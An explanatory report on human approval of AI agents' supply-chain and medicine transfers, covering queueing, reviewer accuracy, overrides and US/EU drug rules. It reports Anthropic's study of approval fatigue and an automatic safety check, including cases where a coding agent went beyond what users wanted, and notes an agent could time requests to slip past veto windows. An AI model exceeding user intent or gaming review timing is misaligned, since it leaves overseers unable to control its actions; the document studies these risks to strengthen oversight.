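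Other proposals start from how much work reviewers can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) would cap their total review time in each period, for example at 100 hours a week, so that they can review each case properly. When cases arrive faster than people can review them, the system in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) accepts a higher error rate and sends fewer cases to reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would instead slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. For irreversible transfers, pausing the less important agents is usually better, because accepting more errors would weaken human approval on the busiest days.

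### Ways to shorten the wait

The easiest remedy is to rank requests by deadline. The medicine request can wait two days, so the manager can first review one that can wait only an hour. Ranking doesn't reduce the total work, though, and requests moved down the list wait longer. It can also fail when she has more requests than she can handle, because she may spend all day on those that are nearly too late while the rest become late too. She should then rank them by how much harm a delay would do. The software should calculate both the deadlines and the harm from stock and travel times, since people who want an answer tend to call everything urgent.

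Grouping related requests saves reading time and lets the manager see their combined effect, but the first request in a group has to wait for the last. If she reviewed all transfers between North and South at 16:00 every day, a request would wait 12 hours on average and never more than 24. That delay would not affect the medicine, but a request with 6 hours of slack could be reviewed too late.

With 9.5 requests an hour, adding a deputy who works as fast as the regular manager reduces the mean time to a decision from 2 hours to about 8 minutes. A deputy on weekend duty could also read Friday evening's request on Saturday, but may not know about the hospital. Even so, a deputy's review on Saturday is better than the regular manager's on Monday if the deputy catches at least 7% of the bad proposals, compared with the manager's 50%. If the deputy catches less than about 11%, however, the company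 would do better with no gate.

A manager can also approve transfers in advance, within limits. Before she leaves on Friday, she could allow the agent to send up to 50 units over the weekend if South's stock falls below three days' sales. Because she has to decide without knowing what will happen on Saturday, the permission should be small and end on Monday morning.

Some of the work can start before she answers, as long as the medicine stays in North's cold store. The company can reserve the 300 units, pack the boxes there, and book a truck that it can cancel for free. If booking and packing normally take 4 of the 48 hours, doing them early makes the deadline 4 hours later and saves about $330 on the weekend request. If she rejects the transfer, the company has wasted some labour and kept the stock from other uses for a while.

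### When nobody answers

If an approval request reaches its deadline without an answer, the software needs a default response. Temporal's sample program cancels the action. But cancelling can also be irreversible: for the medicine, South would lose about 300 sales, worth $12,000, that it could not recover.

With the figures used so far, sending the goods is the better default until about 15% of proposals are bad. At 5%, the transfer gains about $6,000 on average. But a small company might reasonably refuse to let software risk $50,000 when nobody has answered the approval request.

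The agent could instead send only the 50 units that North can safely spare. They cover one day of South's sales, which gives the manager another day to answer. The extra truck costs $1,500, so it is worthwhile only if she is likely to be more than 18 hours late. On the ordinary weekend she is 14 hours late, so the company should accept the delay. With a public holiday on Monday, the small shipment would save $2,000 of sales for $1,500.

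If the approver doesn't answer, the software should try a deputy and then someone more senior before applying a default. A manager should choose the default for each product in advance, and the software should include it in the approval request, for example "If nobody answers by 18:00 on Sunday, the agent will cancel". Otherwise the programmer makes the choice, and may have treated it as a purely technical matter.

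A veto window makes silence count as consent from the start. The agent announces what it will do and when, and goes ahead unless someone objects. If the window ends before the slack runs out, the delay loses no sales. But the window doesn't guarantee that a person has looked at the proposal before the agent acts, and a longer queue makes it less likely that anyone has. Suppose the window lasts 2 hours and the manager works through her requests in order. At 8 requests an hour, fewer than 2% of the actions would go ahead before she had decided on them, but at 9.5 an hour, 37% would.

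A veto window that runs over a weekend may protect nothing, and an agent that raises its requests on Friday evenings would get most of them through, whether or not anyone intended that. The company can require every window to include some working hours, but then a request with little slack may miss its deadline. Veto windows suit actions that are easy to reverse or can't cause large losses, which rules out the medicine transfer.

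### The case for removing most gates

All these remedies add rules and staff to an approval step that some people expect to disappear. The research company Gartner predicts that AI will resolve 60% of supply-chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031 (*60% of Supply Chain Disruptions Will Be Resolved Without Human Intervention*, 2026). In a survey of 469 chief executives and other senior leaders, 8 in 10 expected "autonomous business" to be the dominant form of business by 2030 (Gartner, *Chief Supply Chain Officers Must Shift to an Autonomous Business Mindset*, 2026).

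The main argument against waiting for approval is that it takes time. Gieger and Metzger write that agents can now detect a problem, decide what to do and act in minutes, where companies once needed days. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026) gives the example of a ship that detects a security risk in the Red Sea, reroutes itself around Africa, reallocates stock and renegotiates deliveries within minutes, with no human involved. For a ship approaching danger, an approval that took even a few hours might come too late to be useful. Slow approval can also fail as a control. Procurify warns that people start working around the process when purchase requests take more than 72 hours.

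Gartner itself advises companies to limit full automation to low-risk decisions for now, because the technology is immature and data are often unavailable, and to prepare for people to intervene quickly when an automated decision fails. Its forecast is also based on the number of disruptions, regardless of their size. If agents resolved the smallest 60%, people could still be deciding most of the cases where a company stands to lose a lot.

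Speed also matters less when goods have to travel. Deciding on the medicine in one minute instead of one day gains nothing, because the request has two days of slack and the truck takes two days either way. Much of the time that AI saves is in work done before the approval. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* reports that planners at Microsoft's cloud business used to need about a week to work out what had changed in the demand plan and why, and that a language model reduced this to minutes. Microsoft also estimates that a question-answering system saved planners about 23% of the time they spent investigating how the company would fill orders. The planners still confirm that the plans meet business needs, so a company can become much faster and still require human approval.

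A quick decision also helps less if someone later reopens it. Gartner surveyed 151 leaders who had recently made a large investment in their supply network, such as changing sites or suppliers, and found that 72% had revisited a final approval at least once, which contributed to delays (*72% of Supply Chain Leaders Revisit Final Approvals for Network Decisions*, 2026). Gartner doesn't regard revisiting an approval as a failure, because being able to stop or reverse an investment can prevent larger losses.

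Gieger and Metzger favour more autonomy, but they warn that a poorly governed system makes wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale. They also warn that companies with similar data and software may all rush to the same suppliers and trucks. Requiring human approval slows that rush, although managers who read the same news might approve the same orders anyway.

The argument for removing gates is strongest for routine requests. In SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale*, Arun Kumar of the consultancy Altimetrik argues that auditing every AI model creates bottlenecks that defeat the purpose of automation. He would concentrate oversight on expensive failures, let software choose carton sizes on its own, and give a model more authority only after it reaches a set accuracy at each stage. Queueing theory supports his argument. If a manager receives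 9.5 requests an hour and the company stops sending her the half that are for goods like gloves, the mean time to a decision on the rest falls from 2 hours to about 11 minutes.

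## How well managers judge AI proposals

With fewer requests, the manager has more time for each one, but she can still approve a bad transfer, reject a good one, or change a good one for the worse. Researchers have mostly studied the approval of bad proposals separately from the rejection or worsening of good ones. A large recent test of whether people stop dangerous actions used a coding agent. The evidence on good decisions being rejected or made worse comes mainly from companies that let staff overrule their planning software.

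### Catching bad proposals

The 13.6% detection rate used earlier comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

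Only 143 testers refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to a language model that decides whether to block an action, and it blocked 937 of them.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

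The testers also got worse with practice, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. With the medicine's figures, the gate would be worth about $140 per proposal if a manager caught 17% of bad transfers, but it would lose about $160 if she caught only 5%. The loss would be smaller if she also stopped rejecting good transfers, which is likely if she approves nearly everything.

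Fatigue can't explain why testers missed 83% of the commands early on. Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which can affect even the first request of the day. If an agent is right 95 times out of 100, a manager learns that checking its work rarely changes anything. She may also take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, although software can warn her only about problems it can detect. Or the testers may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

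Data from ordinary use look similar. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and 62% have at some point switched the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of preference, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans.

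Anthropic sells this product, and it published the study to explain why the automatic check would replace permission requests as the default. It still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones a business runs on).

The 5% figure isn't a fair comparison for a manager who reviews only a few large transfers a day. Unlike the testers, she is also responsible for the result, knows the depots, and reads a table instead of a line of code. But the testers could see the danger in the command itself, while a bad transfer can look exactly like a good one, as the 300 units do to anyone who hasn't heard about the hospital's order.

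People with relevant knowledge sometimes do better. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes a study by Fogliato and colleagues of staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Because of a technical fault, the software sometimes gave them the wrong risk score, and they were more likely to overrule it in those cases. They presumably had information about the family that didn't depend on the score. The manager's rate could therefore be well above 13.6%, but a company would have to measure it.

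### An inventory game with an AI adviser

Managers can improve mediocre orders as well as stop bad ones. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 people in a classroom. Each player managed the stock of one product at a time in an online game based on real sales patterns from the fashion retailer H&M. In every period the player ordered stock, some of which arrived later. Unmet demand was lost, and leftover stock cost money.

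Each person played with three products (swimwear, a blazer and trousers) and had a different kind of help with each, in random order. The score is the player's profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock. A perfect score of 1 is usually impossible.

| Who decided each order | Average score |
|---|---|
| A standard formula | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
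| An AI agent that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| The AI agent, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw the AI agent's recommendation and reasons | **0.534** |

People who decided each order with the AI's advice scored about 11% higher than the AI alone. They also did better than people who had only the formula, so both the AI and the person improved the results. These differences were statistically significant, and Baek and colleagues had registered their hypotheses before the experiment.

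#### Why people improved on the AI

The clearest example is the trousers, because a quarter of the orders for them never arrived. The formula sets a target for total stock and subtracts whatever is in transit. It kept counting the lost orders as in transit, so the order quantities it produced were too small. The AI could have detected this, but it sometimes followed the formula anyway. The players ordered more than the AI recommended.

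With the other products, players reacted to sudden changes in demand and to the seasons. In summer, for example, they ordered fewer blazers than the AI recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. They didn't need private knowledge to do this, since the sales history and deliveries were on the screen. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and AI used the same kind of reasoning but made different mistakes, which let one correct the other.

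Guidance every four periods didn't have the same effect, and the average was slightly below that of the AI alone. Players gave sensible advice, such as telling the AI to ignore the figure for stock in transit, but the AI still placed the orders. Baek and colleagues warn that a stronger model, or a better way of turning advice into orders, could narrow the gap or reverse it.

The researchers also ran the AI without people on 1,320 simulated cases, where it showed two weaknesses. It sometimes mistook random variation for a trend, so the formula did better when demand was stable. It also barely adjusted to costs. Working without the formula, the AI had stock left over in 74% of periods when a lost sale cost as much as holding a leftover unit for one period, and in 76% when a lost sale cost 19 times as much. A manager could check for both problems by asking how much history supports a claimed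 trend and whether the quantity reflects the cost of running out.

#### Who benefited

A higher average doesn't prove that any player working with the AI did better than both that player and the AI could do alone. If weak players copied the AI's recommendations and strong players ignored them, the average would still beat both the AI and the average unaided player.

Nobody played the same product both with and without the AI, so Baek and colleagues couldn't measure each person's gain directly. They calculated a minimum instead. Let F₁(t) be the share of people for whom neither their own score nor the AI's would exceed t, and F₂(t) the share who score at most t when they work with the AI. Then, for any t,

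share of people who gain ≥ F₁(t) − F₂(t).

If 70% of people would score at most 0.5 separately but only 30% do so with the AI's advice, at least 40% must have gained. The largest such gap at any score gives the best estimate of this minimum. The estimate was 60% for the swimwear, 30% for the blazer and 36% for the trousers, though the uncertainty is large (12% to 58% for the blazer). The average gain over the better of the person and the AI was clearly positive only for the swimwear.

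The classroom task was also easier than a manager's. Players handled one product at a time with no other work to do, and they had to enter a number for every order, whereas a manager at an approval gate can approve with a click. The game rewarded average profit and included no rare, large losses such as a $50,000 penalty. Newer models may also detect more lost orders, leaving people less to correct. Baek and colleagues note that in earlier research, teams of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone.

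### Overrides at real companies

Companies have tested human judgement on a much larger scale, mostly with older forecasting and pricing software. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied an American car-parts retailer where buyers could override (change or reject) software's recommendations to remove poorly selling products from its stores. The buyers overrode 71% of the recommendations, according to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). They had the opposite problem from the Claude Code users who approved 97% of requests.

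In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, an auto parts retailer followed its buyers' overrides of its software in some stores and ignored them in other, randomly selected stores. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* reports that overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. New parts have little sales history for software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealer, so the retailer doesn't see those sales. The buyers could ask the manufacturers that supplied the dealers about them.

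A later experiment had a better result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that merchants at a chain of spare-parts shops raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation. These merchants changed the demand forecast and an algorithm then decided how much to stock, whereas buyers in the 2020 experiment overruled the final decision. This difference is a plausible explanation for the better result, because the merchants contributed what they knew about demand and left the calculation to the algorithm. But the software and the task also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that changing the forecast is better.

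Even useful knowledge can make a forecast worse if a manager applies it erratically. Let e be the algorithm's error and m the merchant's change. The variance of the new error is

Var(e + m) = Var(e) + Var(m) + 2·Cov(e, m).

The change makes errors less variable only if its covariance with the algorithm's error, Cov(e, m), is below −½·Var(m). It must usually go in the opposite direction from the algorithm's error, and strongly enough to outweigh the variation it adds. In the web appendix to the experiment, Kesavan and colleagues report that the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and had a covariance of −2,065 with the error. Because the covariance counts twice, the variance fell by about 1,770.

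The benefit was very uneven. When Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into ten groups by gross margin, the two groups that earned the most money accounted for 97% of the net gain. In three of the four lowest groups, changes appear to have reduced profit. Yet merchants changed the forecast for about 80% of established products whether margins were high or low.

#### Small changes and optimistic ones

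Older studies of forecasting found a similar waste of effort. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies. On average, forecasters changed 75% of the software's forecasts. At three of the companies, these changes reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 percentage points. Large changes usually improved accuracy, while small ones had little effect or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large changes only when they have a good reason, because doing so takes some courage.

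Reductions also helped more than increases. More than a third of the increases at those three companies were in the wrong direction, probably because forecasters were too optimistic about promotions and price cuts. If the companies had allowed only reductions, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 percentage points. The fourth company, a retailer, is harder to judge because its staff often raised forecasts to allow for extra stock instead of predicting the most likely demand.

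*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' changes to the algorithm's forecasts typically improved them for only just over half of the products. There was little evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they often responded to irrelevant cues. The project page *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that overrides at a large retailer helped when sales history was short or conditions were uncertain, but could do harm when managers faced pressure from others.

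Changing the medicine transfer slightly, from 300 units to 290, would alter the expected result by about $35, hardly more than the $25 cost of a review. Larger changes based on something the manager knows, such as a cut to 50 units, tend to help.

#### Blocking human price changes at Zalando

The fashion retailer Zalando lets an algorithm set most of its prices, but category managers can propose larger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the company blocks those discounts. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

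They started with about 33,000 products in 12 countries and chose the half of the proposed changes that the company's software expected to do worst. Over 15 days, blocking these changes raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. That percentage is probably so large because profit on these products was close to zero to begin with. One weakness of the managers' prices was that the discount was the same in every country, while the algorithm could adjust to each market.

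A larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every human price change for 13 days. On the products whose prices managers had wanted to change, revenue fell by 38%, but overall profit did not change significantly. Blocking the changes that the software expected to do well reduced profit, so Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking only those with poor predicted results. The experiment was too short to show whether unsold clothes would later have needed even larger discounts.

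If applied to transfers, such a rule could block the most valuable overrides. Suppose the manager cuts the shipment to 50 units to protect the hospital. Using only the recorded orders, the simulator would predict a gain of about $500 instead of $9,000, so the rule would reject her edit. A large predicted loss justifies asking her for an explanation, but not overruling her.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a mathematical study of managers who impose an upper limit on an algorithm's decision. The limit usually adds nothing if the algorithm keeps improving with more data, but it can help when the algorithm lacks important information, uses the wrong model or has faulty data. Overrides should therefore be most useful for new products, unusual events and orders missing from the system.

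### Fewer and larger requests

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people to approve fewer, more important decisions. Users reject 3% of permission requests and 39% of plans, which supports this, although they were not randomly assigned to review one or the other. The margin figures from the spare-parts chain also suggest that most of the benefit of human judgement comes from a small share of decisions.

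At the fashion retailer Zara, most managers were more likely to depart from the software's recommended prices when they had too many to check, according to IESE Business School. Overload might therefore lead managers to reject good transfers instead of approving bad ones. In the earlier calculation, rejecting 15% of the good transfers was enough to cancel the gate's value.

Requests can also become too large to check item by item. Zalando's pricing managers approve discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they check only whether the overall discount level fits the country's limits. A manager can read a week's transfers between North and South line by line, but not those for every depot in the country.

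The order of requests may also matter. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecast meetings change more of the early items and then approve the later ones with little scrutiny. That is only an anecdote, but it is another reason to put the requests with the most at stake first when deadlines allow.

### An automatic first check

Automatic checks have the strongest test results of these remedies, at least for coding. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the planted commands. An earlier Anthropic report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, found that the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

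The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanation. Anthropic removed the explanation so that the agent's arguments couldn't lead to a bad decision. A company could design a check for transfers the same way, giving it the quantities, stock levels and policy but not the agent's argument for the transfer.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

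A good check changes which transfers a manager needs to review. Suppose 5% of transfers are bad and a check stops 89% of those. Only about 0.6% of the transfers that reach the manager would then be bad. If she catches half of the bad transfers she sees, asking her is worthwhile only when at least 1.2% are bad. But a check that reads only the company's records can't stop 89% of bad transfers if many of them result from missing information, and those transfers still need her review.

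Telling a manager that a transfer has passed the check could increase automation bias. The screen should state what the check did and did not cover, such as "quantity and expiry dates checked, unrecorded orders not checked".

### Asking for the manager's view first

A recommendation can influence a manager before she has thought about the problem. The software could ask her how many units North can spare this week before showing the proposed 300. If she remembers the hospital, she will answer 50, and the difference will be hard to miss. If she saw the 300 first, she might only check that North has that many.

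Having managers decide before they see the AI's proposal makes each review slower, and the experiments described so far didn't test it. In Baek and colleagues' game, players saw the AI's recommendation before they decided and still improved on it. Researchers often study the effect of advice by asking people to decide, showing them the AI's answer and letting them revise. Baek and colleagues point out that this method doesn't work for a series of orders, because each order changes the stock available for later ones. It could still suit a single large transfer.

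There is more evidence on what to ask managers. Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) studied predictions of how long surgery would take. According to Chen and colleagues, the study recommends asking people how much to adjust a prediction for what they know, rather than asking for their own prediction, and then giving that adjustment to the algorithm. Brau and colleagues compared ways of combining judgement with demand forecasts. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) reports that, in the laboratory and usually in the field, building the judgement into the forecasting method worked better than changing the forecast afterwards.

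These results support asking the manager whether North has promised stock that nobody has recorded, as the sample request does, rather than how many units she would send.

### Planted test cases

A company can measure its managers' attention as Anthropic did with the testers, by planting a bad proposal among the real ones. The software must refuse to carry out a planted proposal even if a manager approves it. Managers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which proposals are planted.

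Small tests give only rough results. If she caught 10 of 20 planted transfers, her true detection rate would probably be between 30% and 70%, above the roughly 11% needed for the gate to pay for itself. If she caught 2 of 20, the rate could be from about 3% to 30%, so the company would need more tests. Twenty reviews at $25 each cost $500, one hundredth of the hospital's penalty.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Doubled quantities and changed depots are easy to plant, but an automatic check should catch them anyway. To test whether a manager uses her own knowledge, the company could plant a transfer that ignores an order she took by phone the day before.

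Planted cases might also keep managers alert, since someone who never sees an error may stop looking for one. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether this works, because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

### Comparing overrides with results

A company can also record each override with its reason and later compare the override with what happened. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for forecast changes, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

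After Zara gave managers easier-to-interpret feedback on the revenue their prices had earned, those who had overridden the software most began to follow it more, IESE Business School reports. Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for correcting systematic bias in people's changes improved forecasts. If the manager of South always asked for 20% more than she needed, the company could subtract the excess.

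Overrides can also reveal information the software lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where workers often packed orders in smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended. The algorithm had not accounted for goods that fold or compress. When the company changed its recommendations for orders that workers were likely to override, overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

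Rejections are harder to learn from because, as in a back-test, the company sees only one of the two outcomes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet discuss a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which even a rational person may never learn how good a machine is, because she sees results only when she acts. For cheap goods, a company could choose at random which rejections to follow, as the car-parts retailer did with its buyers' overrides. For the medicine, it would have to simulate the rejected transfer afterwards using actual demand.

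Judging one manager this way takes time. If she reviews two transfers a day and 5% are bad, she sees only about 25 bad ones in a working year. Her approval rate can be measured sooner but means little by itself, because a manager who approves 97% of transfers could have an excellent agent or could have stopped reading the proposals. The company also needs to know how many of the bad transfers she refused.

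## Medicines: when the law requires a named person to decide

A manager can judge a transfer well and still lack the legal authority to make part of the decision. Moving an ordinary medicine between two depots of one company is usually simple, because neither US federal rules nor the EU's distribution guidelines name a specific person who must approve it. A planner's approval may have no legal effect on related decisions, such as changing the medicine's packing procedure, ordering morphine from another depot or putting a returned shipment back on sale, because the law is stricter about these.

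### A warning letter about AI agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected it in October 2025, the company told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which are the instructions for making and checking each product.

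In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the FDA objected that nobody had properly reviewed the company's AI-written documents. It said the company must check such documents for accuracy and for compliance with the manufacturing rules. The letter cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

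The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without first showing that its manufacturing process worked reliably, which is called process validation. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. As with the hospital's missing order, a person who only proofread the agent's text could have missed the omission, but anyone who already knew the rules would have noticed it.

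Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote to it. If the company resumes production and uses AI for work covered by the manufacturing rules, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and approve any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

This was an extreme case. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the FDA had never before cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its manufacturing duties. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. An attorney interviewed in Eglovitch's *FDA warns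 firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the letter doesn't mean the agency is against AI.

The warning letter suggests how the FDA would treat some of the documents around a stock transfer. If an agent at a drug manufacturer rewrote the procedure for packing the chilled medicine, the quality unit, not just a logistics manager, would have to approve the new version, because bad packing can spoil the product. The letter doesn't establish that a person must approve every transfer, since it concerned production documents and, like any warning letter, applied existing rules to one company without creating new ones.

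The manufacturing rules also cover the "holding" (storage) of drugs, so an agent's recommendation to sell medicine that had been too warm for an hour would probably need clearance from the quality unit. The letter does not prevent the planner from deciding whether to send 200 units or 300, which is mostly a commercial question.

### What counts as a signature

Where an FDA rule does require a record or a signature, the company can keep it electronically if it meets the conditions in *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called Part 11, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Part 11 covers electronic records that other FDA rules require or that companies submit to the agency. It doesn't specify which actions need a signature, and some required records don't need one. For example, the FDA's rule on manufacturers' distribution records, 21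 CFR 211.196, requires the product, recipient, date, quantity and lot number, but no signature.

A manager's approval of an ordinary transfer may therefore fall outside Part 11. A company might still apply Part 11 to every medicine transfer, because running one approval system is easier than deciding each time which of two to use.

| Part 11 requires | For the medicine transfer |
|---|---|
| The signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature | The record has to distinguish "approved" from "reviewed". |
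| A signature that belongs to one person, whose identity the company has verified | A login shared by everyone who manages North doesn't qualify. |
| At least two components, such as a user ID and a password, unless the signature uses biometrics | The manager enters both for her first approval in a session and at least one for each later approval. |
| A link between signature and record that prevents copying by ordinary means | Nobody can attach her approval of 50 units to an order for 300. |
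| A secure, time-stamped audit trail that preserves earlier entries | If she changes 300 to 50, an inspector can still read the 300. |
| Checks on authority and, where appropriate, on the order of steps | The software refuses her signature if she lacks authority, and it can hold the transfer until she has signed. |

Many approval screens let a user who has already logged in approve with a single click, which can fail the third requirement. During one continuous session, she doesn't have to re-enter both components of her signature, but each signature still needs one that only she can use, such as her password. If she leaves and comes back later, she has to enter both components again.

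An AI agent can't provide the signature. Part 11 defines an electronic signature as one that an individual makes, adopts or authorises as the legally binding equivalent of a handwritten one. Only that person may use it. A company that gave the agent the manager's ID and password would break that rule, and she would be responsible for actions under her signature under the written policies that Part 11 requires. The company must also certify to the FDA, with a handwritten signature, that it intends its electronic signatures to be legally binding.

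Linking each signature to its record also limits how approvals can be reused. Software that reuses last week's approval can show an inspector the original decision, but it can't present the old signature as a new one on this week's order.

A Part 11 record doesn't have to include what the manager saw before she signed, unlike the fuller approval record described earlier. It could meet every requirement in the table without containing any simulation results, stock figures or reasons.

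### Controlled drugs and moves within one company

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has much more specific rules for drugs that people may abuse. Federal law sorts these drugs into five schedules, and Schedule II contains the most tightly controlled drugs with an accepted medical use, such as morphine. The DEA's *Electronic Orders for Controlled Substances* (2005) introduced an electronic version of the order form that the law requires for distributing Schedule I and II drugs.

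Suppose North and South stored morphine instead of the chilled medicine. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for electronic orders*, an electronic order is valid only if the purchaser signs it with a digital signature that the DEA issued to the purchaser or the purchaser's agent. The "agent" here is a person acting for the purchaser, not an AI agent. The order must also include a unique tracking number, both parties' DEA registration numbers, the supplier's name and address, the date of signing, the drug, the package size and the number of packages.

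A digital signature, like the hash in the guarded-commit design, stops matching if anyone changes the order after it is signed. Under 21 CFR Part 1311, only the certificate holder may use the private key that creates the signature. An AI agent could fill in every field of the order, but it would have to leave the signing to that person.

In a transfer, the receiving depot takes the purchaser's role, so someone authorised to order for South would have to sign, even though the main commercial risk is that North runs short. The company would also need approval from North's manager, because South's signature wouldn't show that anyone at North had agreed to give up the stock.

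The rule covers a move within one company only if that move counts as a distribution. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distributions requiring a Form 222 or a digitally signed electronic order* (2005) requires the paper form or its electronic equivalent for "each distribution" of a Schedule I or II drug, apart from listed exceptions such as exports and deliveries to registered laboratories. FindLaw's version of the same section includes exceptions added later, such as returns by patients during a recall. None of the exceptions covers moves between a company's own registered sites.

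Federal law also defines distribution as delivering a drug, whether or not anyone sells it. Depots that supply customers from different addresses generally need separate DEA registrations. Moving morphine from North to South therefore requires the order form, even though the owner stays the same.

The US drug-tracing law, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act, has a different test. Companies must pass on tracing information in a "transaction", which the Act defines as a transfer that changes a product's owner. It also excludes distribution within a manufacturer or between affiliated companies. Sending the 300 units south therefore doesn't require the tracing documents that accompany a sale. But when South later sells them, the company must give the buyer tracing information, so its records must still show which packages went where.

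### The Responsible Person in the EU

EU law requires wholesale distributors to follow the European Commission's *Guidelines of 5 November 2013 on Good Distribution Practice of medicinal products*. The guidelines cover storage and transport as well as sales, and they apply to manufacturers that distribute their own products. The glossary defines transport as moving medicines between two locations, which includes a trip between two depots with the same owner.

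Every wholesale distributor must designate a Responsible Person with experience, knowledge and training in good distribution practice. National law sets the required qualifications, and under the guidelines a pharmacy degree is desirable. The Responsible Person's duties include approving suppliers and customers, managing recalls, and deciding what happens to returned or rejected medicines. They can delegate these duties but remain responsible for them.

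Approving transfers between the company's own depots isn't on the list, so a planner can do it if she follows procedures that the Responsible Person has approved, signed and dated. Under the guidelines, everyone involved in distribution should also be trained before they start, and people who handle temperature-sensitive products should have additional, specific training. A planner who had only moved gloves therefore wouldn't qualify to take over the chilled medicine, even for a weekend.

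Her approval also can't override the storage conditions. The European Commission's *Good Distribution Practice for Medicinal Products for Human Use* (2014), a set of questions and answers on the guidelines, says the storage limits apply at every stage of the journey, even if the manufacturer agrees to up to six hours of transport at 2 to 25°C. The answers aren't legally binding, but a company that sent the medicine in an ordinary truck because a manager had approved it would have a weak defence.

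Distributors should also send out the stock that expires first and document any exception. If the agent chose the newest 300 units for South so that they would last longer, it would need to record that reason. The manager would not know about the exception if the request gave only the quantity.

#### Validating an AI agent

A distributor should demonstrate that a computer system produces the desired results "accurately, consistently and reproducibly" before using it. An agent built on a language model would have difficulty meeting this standard, as the erratic orders in the Beer Game showed.

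The company could deal with this by treating the agent's proposal as a draft and validating the commit adapter, which can behave identically every time. It would have to show that the adapter never releases an unapproved order, changes a quantity or picks a blocked batch. The company should still test the agent, but it wouldn't have to show that the agent always proposes the same transfer.

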